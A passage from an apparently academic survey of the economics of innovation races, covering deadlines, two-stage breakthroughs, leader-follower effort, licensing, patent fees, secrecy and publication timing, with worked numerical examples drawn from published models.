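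The running example shows why this is plausible. The two partners receive 40 between them. If they agreed to give it all to whoever makes the breakthrough, they would be back in the winner-takes-all race, with a prize of 40. Both would work at full effort until the belief fell to 0.125, after 4.9 years, which maximizes their joint payoff. A place would be worth 4.46 instead of 3.89, and any earlier deadline would only cut off profitable work. Wu has shown that a contract based on each person's effort at the moment of the breakthrough can do the same, without a record of earlier effort.

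These contracts require evidence that a team may not have, such as whose idea solved the problem or how hard each partner was working that day. Partners without this evidence can still agree on a deadline. The deadline in *Collaborating* is best understood as a substitute for information about individuals, though a fairly weak one in this example.

### Two breakthroughs before one date

Many projects need more than one success. A drug has to work in animals before it can enter human trials, and a prototype has to exist before a factory can make copies. If both successes must come before a fixed date T, a first success at time t leaves T − t for the second.

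Let the hazard rate at full effort be one a year in each stage, and let s be the time left. Somebody who has already made the first breakthrough finishes with probability 1 − e^(−s). Somebody who has made none needs two successes, and finishes with probability 1 − e^(−s)(1 + s). With a deadline of three years:

| Date | Chance of finishing after a first breakthrough | Chance of finishing without one | Difference |
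| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 1 year | 86% | 59% | 27 points |
| 2 years | 63% | 26% | 37 points |
| 2.5 years | 39% | 9% | 30 points |
| 2.75 years | 22% | 3% | 19 points |

The last column shows how much a first breakthrough on each date adds to the chance of finishing. The gain is small at the start, when there is plenty of time for both successes, and near the end, when there is too little time for the second. It equals se^(−s), where s is the number of years left, and peaks when one year is left, which is the average wait for a single success.

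So the date of the first breakthrough now affects effort, even though each search is memoryless and everybody knows that the project is feasible. Suppose that finishing is worth 5 and a year of full effort costs 1. After a first breakthrough, continuing with s years left is worth 4(1 − e^(−s)), and the worker keeps going until the last day. Without a breakthrough, the worker stops when the value of having one falls to 1, the average cost of making it, which happens with about three and a half months left.

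Kim and Taylor (2025), in *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines*, use the same arithmetic to compare two ways of solving one problem. A direct method needs one success, which arrives at a rate of 1 a year. A new method needs two, one to master it and one to apply it, each arriving at a rate of 2 a year, so both methods take a year on average. Within half a year, the direct method succeeds with probability 39% and the new one with probability 26%. Within two years, the probabilities are 86% and 91%. The new method is more likely to succeed when the deadline is more than about 1.26 years away.

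Extending the deadline after the first success changes how the new method compares with the direct one. With an initial half-year deadline, the new method's chance of success rises from 26% to 58% if mastering it adds a year. In the contracts that Kim and Taylor analyse, an employer who can see the first success always extends the deadline by the average length of a stage. For projects with a moderate return, the employer starts with the new method and switches to the direct one if the deadline is close and the first success has not come.

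### When only the worker sees the first success

An employer often can't check whether a first breakthrough has happened. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a sponsor who pays for a two-stage project and a researcher who may divert the money. While the researcher diverts it, progress stops and the researcher gets a private benefit of φ a year. Only the researcher sees the first success, but both see the finished project. The project is known to be feasible, so the sponsor would keep paying an honest researcher until it was finished.

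For a project with a single stage, the sponsor's best contract has one deadline,

T = (1/λ) ln((λW − c)/φ)

and a reward of φ(1/λ + T − t) for success at time t. Here W is the project's value to the sponsor and c the yearly running cost. With λ = 1, W = 5, c = 1 and φ = 0.5, the deadline comes after 2.1 years, and the reward falls from 1.54 on the first day to 0.5 on the last. The reward has to cover what the researcher could still gain by idling until the deadline, and that amount shrinks with time.

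With two stages, a single deadline works badly, because a researcher who has no first success near the deadline will give up the search and divert the money. Firing everyone who reports no progress by some earlier date would not help, since researchers who had made none would falsely report it. Green and Taylor's best contract has a soft deadline, which their formulas place at 1.4 years in the example. A researcher who reports a first success then has 1.6 more years to finish. One who reports none goes on probation, during which the sponsor ends the project at random, at a constant rate of 0.64 a year. A researcher who makes the breakthrough on probation reports it at once and also has 1.6 years from that day to finish.

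The time left for the second stage therefore depends on the date of the first breakthrough only up to the soft deadline:

| First breakthrough after | Time left for the second |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 2 years |
| 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 2 years, on probation | 1.6 years |
| 3 years, on probation | 1.6 years |

A researcher gains nothing by falsely reporting progress, because the 1.6 years of diverted money this would bring are worth 0.78, the same as a place on probation. A researcher who really has made the breakthrough prefers a guaranteed 1.6 years to the risk of losing the project halfway through.

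Random termination makes better use of the limited time the sponsor can grant than a fixed deadline does. With half a year left, the chance of two successes is 9%, while a coin toss between stopping at once and continuing for a full year gives 13% for the same expected time. Green and Taylor acknowledge that no sponsor announces such a lottery, but they point to research funders whose rules are vague about what happens when a report is late, which may feel much the same to the researcher.

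### Early success as a claim on later work

Moroni (2014), in *Experimentation in Organizations*, models a project with several workers and several milestones, any of which may be impossible. The manager sees who reaches a milestone but not who is working. Workers become more doubtful the longer a milestone remains unreached, so the pay for reaching it has to rise. A worker who thinks the milestone is possible with probability q will try only if success pays at least c/(λq), where c is the cost of effort and λ is the rate of success if the milestone is possible. With λ = 0.2 and c = 1, the minimum pay is 10 when q is 0.5 and 20 when q is 0.25.

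Rising pay tempts workers to wait, and a worker who has secretly waited is also more optimistic than the manager assumes. To prevent such waiting, the manager has to pay workers more than their costs. The surplus in later stages also tempts workers to sit back in the first stage and let a colleague reach the milestone. In some projects, preventing this is so expensive that the manager keeps some workers idle until somebody reaches the first milestone, even though all are equally able.

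The manager also prefers to reward an early success with better terms later. Since paying workers this surplus is costly, the manager normally allows less experimentation than would be efficient. Giving a successful worker a longer deadline rewards the worker and corrects part of this shortfall, whereas a cash bonus costs money without correcting it. Workers who succeed early face fewer competitors and have more time and higher bonuses in the next stage. Those who don't succeed get less time than they would in a single-stage project. Early luck can therefore lead two equally able people to very different careers.

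Pay rises with time in Moroni's model and falls in Green and Taylor's, mainly because Moroni's workers become less confident that the project can succeed as they fail, while Green and Taylor's researcher knows that it can. Moroni suggests that a government that wants a vaccine offer a prize that increases until a set date, when the contest ends. If the development has separate steps, winners of the early ones should get longer deadlines for the rest.

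### Silence as the date approaches

A deadline can also stop partners from telling each other about a success. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, consider two people raising money for a joint venture. Each can succeed without the other knowing, and either can launch the venture at any time. A second success adds less than the first, and every year of delay leaves both of them worse off.

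Suppose that each partner values a first success at 2 and a second at 0.5, that delay costs each of them 0.1 a year, and that a year of full effort costs 1 and brings success at a rate of 1. Nobody would work for the second success alone, so if successes are public, the first one ends the project. Far from the deadline, each partner works at only a tenth of full effort, because putting off work causes some delay but may make the work unnecessary. Bonatti and Hörner's partners slowed down for the same reason. Near the deadline, both partners work as hard as they can.

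When successes are private, a successful partner with more than 3.3 years left announces the success and launches at once. With less time left, the partner stops working and says nothing, hoping that the other will add a second success. The cutoff is 3.3 years because waiting that long lowers the payoff by 0.33, which equals the expected gain from a second success (a two-thirds chance times a value of 0.5).

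The other partner keeps working because the silence might mean that neither has succeeded. Once each has put in 1.1 units of effort, the chance that the colleague still has no success has fallen to one third, and more work is no longer worthwhile. If the whole project has a deadline of 1.1 years or less, partners without a success work at full effort throughout.

As a result, teams launch either early or on the last day. Campbell and colleagues find that one finite deadline is best for the partners. With this deadline, they do better when they can hide their successes, because a partner who expects to profit from a secret success works harder to achieve one. If the deadline is too short, they may do better when successes are public, because hiding a success then only delays the launch.

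### A leader who waits and a chaser who gives up

In *Chasing Contests*, one contestant starts with one breakthrough and needs one more, while the other needs two. Both have until the deadline T. The leader is present-biased, meaning he counts today's effort in full but multiplies everything later by a factor β below 1.

At any moment, the leader works if c is less than βλ(W − V). Far from the deadline, V is high because he can still win later, so he puts off the work. With W = 5, c = 1, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a leader without a rival would start working 1.4 years before the deadline. A chaser who might win lowers V, so the leader starts earlier, and he starts earlier still once the chaser has made her own first breakthrough.

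The chaser does the opposite, working from the beginning and stopping if her first breakthrough has not come by a certain date. In the same example, she gives up when about four months are left if the leader is working. Without a rival, she would continue until three and a half months were left.

If the organizer announces the chaser's first breakthrough, the leader can wait until he hears of it to start working. If the organizer keeps it secret, he has to guess, and he starts at a date between the two he would choose if he knew whether she had made it. The chaser never stops earlier under secrecy, because a first breakthrough is worth more to her when it doesn't prompt the leader to work. In the paper's numerical examples, however, the leader starts earlier when the organizer announces the breakthrough, unless the deadline is very short. An organizer who wants both to work hard therefore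 has to choose which of them to encourage.

The late start can occur without present bias, but it requires a fixed end date. This limits the paper's comparison with Nokia, because the smartphone contest had no such date. Nokia's managers were slow to respond to the smartphone while they had a lead to protect in mobile phones.

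## Leaders and followers after the first breakthrough

Most patent races have no fixed end date. Grossman and Shapiro study one in which two firms start level and each must complete two stages, which represent research and development. The first firm to complete both wins a prize W, and the other gets nothing. Each firm knows that the project is feasible and sees at once when its rival completes a stage.

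The state of this race is the two firms' positions. A year without a breakthrough does not change them, so effort stays constant until a firm makes one, as in the basic race. A firm can be at the start, ahead, behind, or level with its rival in the last stage, and each position has its own continuation payoff and best effort.

### Working backwards from the last stage

The value of a breakthrough depends on the position it leads to, so the calculation starts at the end. Once both firms have completed the first stage, they are in the basic race. With the numbers from that race's worked example (an effort cost of a²/2, W = 1 and r = 0.1), each firm makes an effort of 0.70, and being in the race is worth V(level) = 0.30 to it.

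Now suppose that only one firm has completed the first stage. The leader, working at a, wins the prize if it succeeds again, and its value drops to V(level) if the follower, working at b, catches up. The follower can gain V(level) at best, and loses everything if the leader finishes:

rV(ahead) = −c(a) + a(W − V(ahead)) − b(V(ahead) − V(level))

rV(behind) = −c(b) + b(V(level) − V(behind)) − aV(behind)

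The effort rule from the basic race then gives

c′(a) = W − V(ahead) for the leader

c′(b) = V(level) − V(behind) for the follower

At the start, a success by either firm makes it the leader and its rival the follower. Since the firms are identical, they choose the same effort a:

rV(start) = −c(a) + a(V(ahead) − V(start)) − a(V(start) − V(behind))

c′(a) = V(ahead) − V(start)

In the example the marginal cost of effort is a, so effort equals the gain from the next breakthrough.

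| Position | Value of a place | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Ahead | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Behind | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Level in the last stage | 0.30 | 0.70 |

After the first breakthrough, the value of the leader's position in the race almost triples, while the value of the follower's falls by more than two thirds. Their combined effort barely rises, from 0.70 to 0.72, but the leader now supplies two thirds of it. The leader wins the race 83% of the time.

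In about a third of races, the follower catches up before the leader wins. The value of the leader's position then falls by 0.23, which raises its gain from winning, so it increases its effort by half. Combined effort jumps to 1.39.

### Which comparisons always hold

Grossman and Shapiro prove some of these rankings for any cost that rises at an increasing rate. The leader always works harder than the follower, because the leader is working for the whole prize and the follower for a place in a level race, which is worth less than half the prize. If the follower catches up, both firms speed up and work harder than they did at the start.

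There is no general rule for how the first breakthrough changes either firm's effort. The leader has a reason to work harder because it is now closer to the prize. A laboratory with no rival would raise its effort from 0.27 in the first stage to 0.36 in the second. But the follower may slow down, and a firm works less hard against a slower rival. The follower has less to gain from its next breakthrough than it had at the start, which lowers its effort, but it has a reason to speed up if the leader does.

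Grossman and Shapiro therefore simulated the race with many different prizes, interest rates and costs. In most cases the leader sped up and the follower slowed down, as in the example. The leader sometimes slowed down when the marginal cost of effort rose only gently. The follower never sped up in these simulations, but it can in theory. Suppose each firm can work at a hazard rate of 1 a year for free or at 2 a year for a cost of 0.27 a year, with W = 1 and no discounting. In one equilibrium, both firms work slowly until the first breakthrough and fast afterwards. The leader speeds up because a second success now wins the prize. The follower speeds up because the leader does, and would stay slow against a slow leader.

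A follower may also drop out. With a fixed cost of 0.04 a year added to the main example, a place in a level race is worth 0.272, but the follower would have to spend at least 0.283 on average to get there. It therefore gives up as soon as its rival completes the first stage. The leader's effort falls slightly, from 0.45 at the start to 0.44, because losing a rival lowers its effort more than its progress raises it. Johnson & Johnson's withdrawal from the RSV race fits this case better than the basic race, since large clinical trials have high fixed costs.

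### Licences, early patents and joint research

A leader could license its first result to the follower. Both firms would then be in the last stage, and their positions would have a combined value of 0.608, compared with 0.586 without a licence. The leader would want at least 0.227 for giving up its lead, and the follower would pay up to 0.249 to skip the first stage, so they can agree on a price.

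The licence saves the follower from repeating the leader's work, but it starts the most intense phase of the race at once. With a prize of 10 instead of 1, the extra rivalry costs the firms more than the licence saves. Their positions would be worth a combined 6.60 with a licence and 6.88 without one, so the leader would not license its result. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, licences are most likely to be profitable when the prize is small, the interest rate is high, or the marginal cost of effort rises steeply.

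Alternatively, the government could grant a patent on the first result, which would force the other firm out. American law requires a patentable invention to be useful, but Grossman and Shapiro note that officials may have some discretion over how much development can remain when they grant the patent. The firms could also run the first stage as a joint venture, setting their effort together and sharing the result, and compete only in the last stage. The arrangements compare as follows in the main example, if the firms split the gain from a licence equally.

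| Arrangement | Effort of each at the start | Value to each at the start | Average time to finish (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 0.35 | 0.180 | 3.1 |
| Licence after the first breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.189 | 2.1 |
| Patent on the first breakthrough | 0.46 | 0.187 | 3.9 |
| Joint venture in the first stage | 0.20 | 0.203 | 3.2 |

The early patent makes the firms slightly better off, but the public waits ten months longer because only one laboratory works on the last stage. The patent also makes the firms race harder for the first result. Grossman and Shapiro find that, for some parameter values, it would raise joint profit measured from the first result onward but lower joint profit measured from the start of the race.

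Even a joint venture can lower profits, because it guarantees that both firms reach the last stage, where competition is most costly. In simulations with high fixed costs or small prizes, the firms earned more by racing from the start, because the one that fell behind would drop out.

### Why a small lead can end a race

A follower in Grossman and Shapiro's race often stays in because a single lucky success lets it catch up with the leader. In some other models, the slightest lead is enough to drive the rival out. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small lead.

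Suppose that a laboratory's hazard rate rises by 0.1 with each year of its own experience. Research costs 4 a year, the prize is 20, and there is no discounting. A laboratory working alone would take four years on average and expect a profit of 4.1. If two laboratories started together and both continued until one succeeded, each would expect to lose 1.2. Research in this race is an investment because its expected return is below its cost for the first two years, until the hazard rate reaches 0.2.

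If one laboratory starts a week before the other and both continue for about four months, the leader will have enough experience to expect a profit even if its rival never leaves, so nothing can drive it out from then on. The follower, still a week behind, would expect a loss, so it would leave at that point. It has no reason to stay for the preceding day either, since staying would cost more than it can expect to earn that day and would not make the leader leave. The same argument applies to each earlier day, back to the start. The follower therefore never begins, and the leader works as if it had no competitor.

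The follower gives up because it can never become the favourite as long as the leader keeps working. It does so even though it would have almost the same chance of making the discovery as the leader if both laboratories worked.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar conclusion for a race in which progress involves no chance. The winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only competitor, and the rival affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Being closer to the finish helps a competitor, but so do valuing the prize more highly, researching more efficiently, and having a different discount rate. A firm that is slightly behind can therefore drive the other out. If patent races work like this, a monopolist may have little to fear from a potential competitor.

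### How a follower can overtake

In the race with the one-week head start, the follower can't leapfrog the leader, that is, overtake it in the experience that determines the chance of success. Fudenberg and colleagues show that rivalry returns when the follower can leapfrog.

When a project has two stages, experience raises a firm's chance of completing the first, but the less experienced firm may still complete it before its rival. If it does, its chance of finishing the whole project jumps, and its rival may leave. This possibility can keep both firms in the first stage even when they would lose money if both continued to the end.

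The date of the first breakthrough matters here even though everybody knows the project is feasible and there is no deadline. In the table in the first section, reaching the last stage is worth 66.7 to a firm if it is alone there and 36.4 to each firm if two are there. Suppose the first stage costs 10 a year and a firm's hazard rate in it again rises by 0.1 with each year of experience. Once its rival has completed the first stage, a firm stays in only if it has more than about 1.7 years of experience, because with less it is too unlikely to catch up.

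The first breakthrough is worth 66.7 if it comes before the other firm has 1.7 years of experience, because the other firm then leaves the race. Just after that point it is worth only 57, because the other firm stays and may catch up. It is worth 52 if the other firm has five years of experience when it comes.

Slow information also makes leapfrogging possible. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, progress is certain, and a firm can take one step in a period or two steps at more than twice the cost. Neither firm sees the other's choice until the period ends. Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader has one step left and the follower has two, and they split the prize if they finish at the same time.

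If the leader always took a single step, the follower would take two and draw level. If the leader always took two, the follower would give up, and the leader would then prefer the single step because it is cheaper. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. The leader takes the single step 60% of the time, and the follower gives up 60% of the time. The follower draws level 24% of the time and so wins 12% of the time, which is just enough to cover its costs.

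In this model, a follower that is two or more steps behind always leaves the race. If the firms learn of each other's moves twice as quickly, the follower competes only when the gap is at most half as large. As the delay in learning of a rival's moves approaches zero, any lead ends the race. The next section covers the different case of a leader that can't tell whether its rival has made a breakthrough.

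### Longer races with random progress

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) study how effort depends on the gap between two competitors when progress is random. Their main model tracks only how far one competitor is ahead of the other. In it, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In a second model, which tracks each competitor's distance from the finish separately, the same pattern holds only under certain conditions.

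Extending the two-stage example to three stages gives the following efforts.

| Breakthroughs a firm still needs | Rival needs 1 | Rival needs 2 | Rival needs 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

In every row of the table, a firm works hardest when its rival is level with it. Each firm starts with an effort of 0.22. If one firm makes the first two breakthroughs, its effort rises to 0.37, almost the same as a firm with no rival, while the other's falls to 0.05. If the firms are level at the last stage, each works more than three times as hard as at the start.

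Hussain gives the example of Eli Lilly's race in the 1970s for synthetic human insulin. The race had four stages, and researchers thought all of them were feasible but could not say how long each would take. He cites Brandenburger and Krishna's observation that the race unfolded much as Harris and Vickers's theory would predict.

A follower can adjust the risk of its research as well as its effort. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which also has two stages and a leader who invests more, the follower is more likely to choose a riskier line of research over a safer one that takes the same effort on average. A firm that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from a bad result. In models where knowledge accumulates, such as Doraszelski's, a follower may also work harder than the leader to catch up, as a later section explains.

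### When a rival's success is also good news

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, a temperature that had seemed impossibly high. The next year another team presented materials that did so at around 90 kelvin. Hundreds of scientists then rushed into the field, according to an account quoted in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019). These researchers had just fallen behind and responded by working harder.

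In Choi's (1991) *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, firms don't know how hard a project is, so a rival's first breakthrough puts them behind but also makes them more optimistic about the project. Choi sums up this optimism as "If you can do that, why not me?" Hussain points out that the follower may then speed up, whereas it would slow down or leave in a model where feasibility is known. Choi suggests that the same effect may explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation.

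Dosis and Muthoo combine this uncertainty with a two-stage race. Two firms decide in each period whether to pay c for a trial, and a firm that has stopped can start again later. If the project is feasible, a trial completes the firm's current stage with probability λ. A single success proves that both stages are feasible. Until then, each failure lowers the belief q that the project is feasible.

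Suppose that one firm has completed the first stage. The other now knows that it can do so too, and stays in if

λ(1 − λ)V(level) ≥ c

The factor 1 − λ is the chance that the leader doesn't finish in the same period. If periods are very short, this factor is close to one, and the condition is the same as in Grossman and Shapiro's race with a fixed cost. A place in the level race must be worth at least the average cost of getting there.

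With λ = 0.2 and c = 1, the follower stays in only if the prize is at least 18.1. This threshold produces an odd effect in the first stage. Since a firm that makes the first breakthrough becomes the leader, both firms stop searching for it when

qλV(ahead) = c

This cutoff is the same as in the one-stage race, except that the leader's value replaces the prize. The leader's value drops sharply at the point where the follower switches from dropping out to staying in the race.

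| Prize | Follower after the first breakthrough | Leader's value | Belief at which the search stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | leaves | 13.0 | 0.38 |
| 19 | stays in | 10.8 | 0.46 |
| 22 | stays in | 13.1 | 0.38 |

If the prize falls from 19 to 18, for instance in a recession, the firms tolerate more failures before they stop searching. The first firm to succeed gains more at the lower prize because it will no longer have a competitor. The prize would have to rise to almost 22 for the firms to search as long as they do at 18.

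The effect occurs only if firms can return after they stop. Just before they stop, neither firm is optimistic enough to spend much more on the first stage, but each would be keen to work on it if the other proved it feasible. Choi's model lacks this effect because a firm that leaves can't return.

With a prize of 19, one firm alone would stop only when its belief fell to 0.36, so it would be more likely to complete a feasible project than two competing firms. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for another two-stage race when the first stage is probably feasible but expensive to research. When the follower would leave, two firms instead stop at the belief that is best for them jointly. They still waste money, because without discounting there is no reason to run two trials at once.

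When the follower would stay in the race after the first breakthrough, being the follower has some value, so the firms also free-ride in the first stage and reduce their effort as the belief nears the cutoff.

After the first success, q is 1 and effort depends only on the firms' positions, not on how long the breakthrough took. This assumes that one success shows that both stages are possible. If the last stage could still prove impossible, the firms would have a new belief about its feasibility, which would start to fall.

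### Fees for releasing a result

In the races described so far, the first breakthrough earns nothing until somebody finishes the project. In practice, a firm can often patent or sell an intermediate result, and its rival can then build on it. In *Research Races*, Llambias and Murphy (2026) ask whether higher patent fees could encourage firms to finish what they start.

In one model, two firms can work on a radical innovation that takes two breakthroughs, or on incremental improvements to their own products, which take one breakthrough each and face no competition. A firm can release the first step of the radical innovation separately, or wait and release both together. Firms pay a fee for each release. Releasing the first step secures its value but allows the rival to start on the second immediately. If the leader keeps the first step to itself, the rival knows that the leader has made it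 but still has to repeat the work.

Suppose the first step sells for 0.6, the second for 0.45 and an incremental improvement for 0.5. Once either firm has released the first step, neither has a reason to work on the second, because improvements pay more and the rival can't take them away. Without a release fee, a leader saves nothing by holding the first step back and risks the rival releasing it first. A fee of 0.4 per release makes early release less attractive, because the leader would earn only 0.2 now and have to pay again for the second step, while releasing both together would earn 0.65.

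Llambias and Murphy find that the outcome moves through up to five patterns as the value of the first step rises:

- Neither firm works on the radical innovation.
- Both work on it, but the one that falls behind switches to incremental improvements.
- Both continue, and neither releases the first step alone.
- Both continue, and only the follower releases the first step when it catches up.
- Whoever makes the first breakthrough releases it at once.

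Effort at the start of the race drops at the point where the follower changes from giving up to staying in because, as in Dosis and Muthoo's model, the first breakthrough is worth more to a firm that expects its rival to give up. After that breakthrough, however, both firms work harder on the radical innovation if the follower stays in.

Higher fees reduce effort as long as they don't change the pattern, because every success earns less. They can also move firms towards the radical innovation and away from early release. If the goal is to complete the radical innovation as soon as possible, the best fee is zero when the second step is valuable enough. Firms will work on it anyway, and an early release speeds them up. A positive fee can be better when the second step is worth little by itself, or when the whole project pays only slightly more than incremental improvements.

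A research subsidy also steers firms towards the radical innovation and raises their effort, but it costs the government money. Llambias and Murphy treat the two policies as partial substitutes, so a government that subsidizes research needs a smaller fee. They judge policies only by the time until the radical innovation is complete, leaving out the cost of the research and the value of the improvements that firms give up. A single fee also has to apply to every project, and a fee that stops firms from abandoning projects with a weak second step slows down projects that need no fee.

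## Breakthroughs kept secret

In the previous section, a follower always knew that it was behind. Firms often can't tell whether they are behind, because they can't see a discovery inside a rival's laboratory the way they can see a patent or a finished product. When the COVID-19 vaccine race began, Oxford-AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used viral vectors, a technology already tried against Ebola. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech worked with messenger RNA (mRNA), which promised faster development but had never been in practical use. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models this choice. Each of two firms can develop the product directly with an old method, which succeeds at rate λ_L, or look for a new method, which it finds at rate μ, and then finish at the higher rate λ_H.

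### How likely is it that the rival already has the method?

Suppose the rival spends all its time looking for the new method and hides it once found. Let m be the belief that it has the method, given that the race is still on. In a short time dt, a rival without the method finds it with probability μ dt, and a rival with the method finishes with probability λ_H dt. If nobody finishes, Bayes' rule gives

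m + dm = (m(1 − λ_H dt) + (1 − m)μ dt)/(1 − mλ_H dt)

and, after dropping terms of order (dt)²,

dm/dt = (1 − m)(μ − λ_H m)

The longer the rival has had to search, the higher m is. But the fact that the race is still going lowers m, because a rival with the method would probably have finished by now. The table compares this belief with the simpler case from the first section, in which a hidden success never ends the race.

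| Years | m if the rival finishes at λ_H = 1 | m if it never finishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 63% |
| 5 | 48% | 92% |

Here μ is 0.5, and the belief m tends to μ/λ_H, or one half, as the race goes on. If finishing took longer on average than finding the method, m would tend to one.

### Which method to pursue

A firm's best method depends on how soon its rival is likely to finish. Suppose the rival finishes at a constant rate h. With the old method, the firm wins with probability λ_L/(λ_L + h). With the new one, it has to get through two stages before the rival finishes, which it does with probability μλ_H/((μ + h)(λ_H + h)). The two are equal when h is

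λ⋆ = μλ_H(1/λ_L − 1/μ − 1/λ_H)

The expected running costs are also equal at this point. If the rival is faster than λ⋆, the old method is better because it needs only one success. The rival's progress works like the deadline in Kim and Taylor's comparison of a one-step and a two-step method.

When firms can see each other's research progress and can't patent the new method, this threshold determines the only Markov perfect equilibrium. If λ⋆ is above λ_H, both firms look for the new method, and the slower one keeps looking even after its rival succeeds. If λ⋆ is below λ_L, both use the old method from the start. If λ⋆ is between λ_L and λ_H, both look for the new method until one finds it, and the other then switches to the old one.

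When progress is private, a firm can't fall back at the right moment. It can only act on m. With μ = 0.5 and λ_H = 1, the new method takes three years on average, and the outcome depends on how long the old one takes:

| Average time with the old method | Progress visible | Progress private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 3.6 years | Old method | Old method |
| 3.6 to 4 years | Search, then fall back if the rival succeeds | Search, then divide effort between the methods |
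| 4 to 5 years | Search, then fall back if the rival succeeds | Search throughout |
| Over 5 years | Search throughout | Search throughout |

In the second row, firms shift partly back to the old method over time. If λ_L is 0.27 (an average of 3.7 years), each firm searches full-time for almost eight months, until m reaches 22%. From then on, a firm without the new method spends 36% of its effort searching for it and 64% on the old one. This split keeps m constant and makes the rival's expected rate of finishing exactly λ⋆. Other symmetric equilibria may exist, but Kim and Poggi show that the race ends soonest in this one.

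In the third row, m never exceeds 0.5, so the rival's expected rate of finishing never exceeds 0.5 either. That is too slow to make the old method attractive, so each firm keeps searching for the breakthrough even though its rival may already have made it.

With λ_L = 0.22, which belongs to the third row, the race takes 1.83 years on average when progress is private and 1.82 when it is visible. It would take 1.5 years if the first firm to find the method shared it. So in this example nearly all the delay comes from the leader not sharing the method, and very little from the follower not knowing the leader has it.

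### Patent or conceal

A patent would let the discoverer sell a licence. When progress is visible, the first firm to find the new method always patents it and licenses it to its rival. When progress is private, the rival learns from a patent application that it is behind, and can negotiate a lower fee by threatening to fall back on the old method.

The size of this effect depends on the prize. In the example with λ_L = 0.22, let each firm spend 1 a year, and suppose that the discoverer makes the licence offer and the rival can only accept or refuse. Suppose also that a rival which finds the method independently can always go on using it, even after somebody else has patented it. The payoffs just after the discovery, if the rival would otherwise go on searching, are:

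| | Prize of 40 | Prize of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discoverer, with patent and licence | 32.6 | 49.0 |
| Discoverer, with secrecy | 32.5 | 49.2 |
| Rival, with patent and licence | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Rival, with secrecy | 5.8 | 9.2 |

A licence shortens the race by a third of a year, which saves the two firms 0.67 in running costs whatever the prize. The rival's gain from learning its position in the race grows with the prize, from 0.56 to 0.83. Once that gain exceeds 0.67, at a prize of about 48, the discoverer does better by keeping the breakthrough secret. The average race then becomes four months longer, so the larger prize slows innovation.

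The example assumes the strongest possible prior-use defence, the legal protection for firms that were already using an invention when someone else patented it. If that defence is weak, a firm that keeps its method secret risks losing it to a rival's patent. With these numbers, firms patent and license whatever the size of the prize when β, the probability that the defence succeeds, is below 87%. Both firms keep their discoveries secret only if β exceeds 96% and the prize is large. Between these two cases, firms would patent some of their discoveries.

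Kim and Poggi also hold each firm's total effort fixed, so a larger prize can bring firms into the race but can't make them work harder, and here a prize of 4.5 is enough to bring them in. In the basic race a larger prize raised effort, so a full comparison would have to weigh that gain against the extra secrecy. Kim and Poggi suggest comparing industries, since a hardware maker can document its prior use with prototypes and production records more easily than a software company can.

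### How long to keep an idea before publishing

In Kim and Poggi's model, a method does not improve after its discovery, but many ideas do improve if their owner keeps working on them. Charles Darwin wanted to give a complete account of natural selection, but in 1858 a second parcel from Alfred Russel Wallace persuaded him that he was about to lose priority, and the Linnean Society heard papers by both men that July. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) uses this case to introduce a race in which two researchers each have an idea at a random time, unknown to the other, and choose how long to develop it, with the first to publish taking everything.

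Let L(d) be the value of being first with an idea that has matured for d years. Waiting a little longer raises this value at the proportional rate L′(d)/L(d), and risks losing all of it if the rival publishes. The best wait makes the two equal:

L′(d)/L(d) = rival's chance per year of publishing

If both have ideas at a constant rate λ, both wait the same length of time no matter when their ideas come, and the right-hand side is λ. Suppose an idea's value grows in proportion to the time spent on it, with interest at 10%. A researcher without rivals would wait ten years. One rival with λ = 0.5 cuts the wait to 1.7 years, and four such rivals cut it to less than six months.

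Secrecy keeps the wait between a breakthrough and its publication above zero. If two rivals each knew that the other had just had the same idea, each would want to publish slightly before the other, so both would publish immediately. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, likewise find that private information tends to protect some of the profit that such a rush would destroy.

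The date of the breakthrough matters if the rate of new ideas changes. Rivals with earlier ideas publish earlier, so a researcher who is about to publish and has heard nothing can conclude that her rival did not have the idea before she did. The danger comes from an idea that the rival had at about the same time as hers or later, and so depends on the rate from that date onward. If h(τ) is the rate at date τ, Bobtcheff and colleagues show that the wait d(τ) follows

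d′(τ) = h(τ) L(d)/L′(d) − 1

Suppose each researcher has ideas at a rate of 0.25 a year until a new instrument arrives at the end of the fourth year, and at 0.5 a year afterwards. If value grows proportionally and interest is negligible, the wait equals the average time that a rival without the idea at date τ still needs to get it.

| Date of the breakthrough | Wait before publishing |
| --- | --- |
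| Start | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 2.8 years |
| 4 years or later | 2 years |

As a field becomes more productive, its researchers publish ideas that are less mature. Bobtcheff and colleagues warn that a rise in patenting may reflect a more intense race rather than better research.

Better tools for developing ideas lead researchers to wait longer before submitting, because an extra month of work is worth more. Concentrating rewards in the most prestigious journals also lengthens the wait. If journals become better at improving weak submissions, researchers submit sooner, but the total time from idea to publication can rise. When two researchers differ in ability, the more able one waits longer because her rival is less of a threat.

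### Progress that keeps arriving

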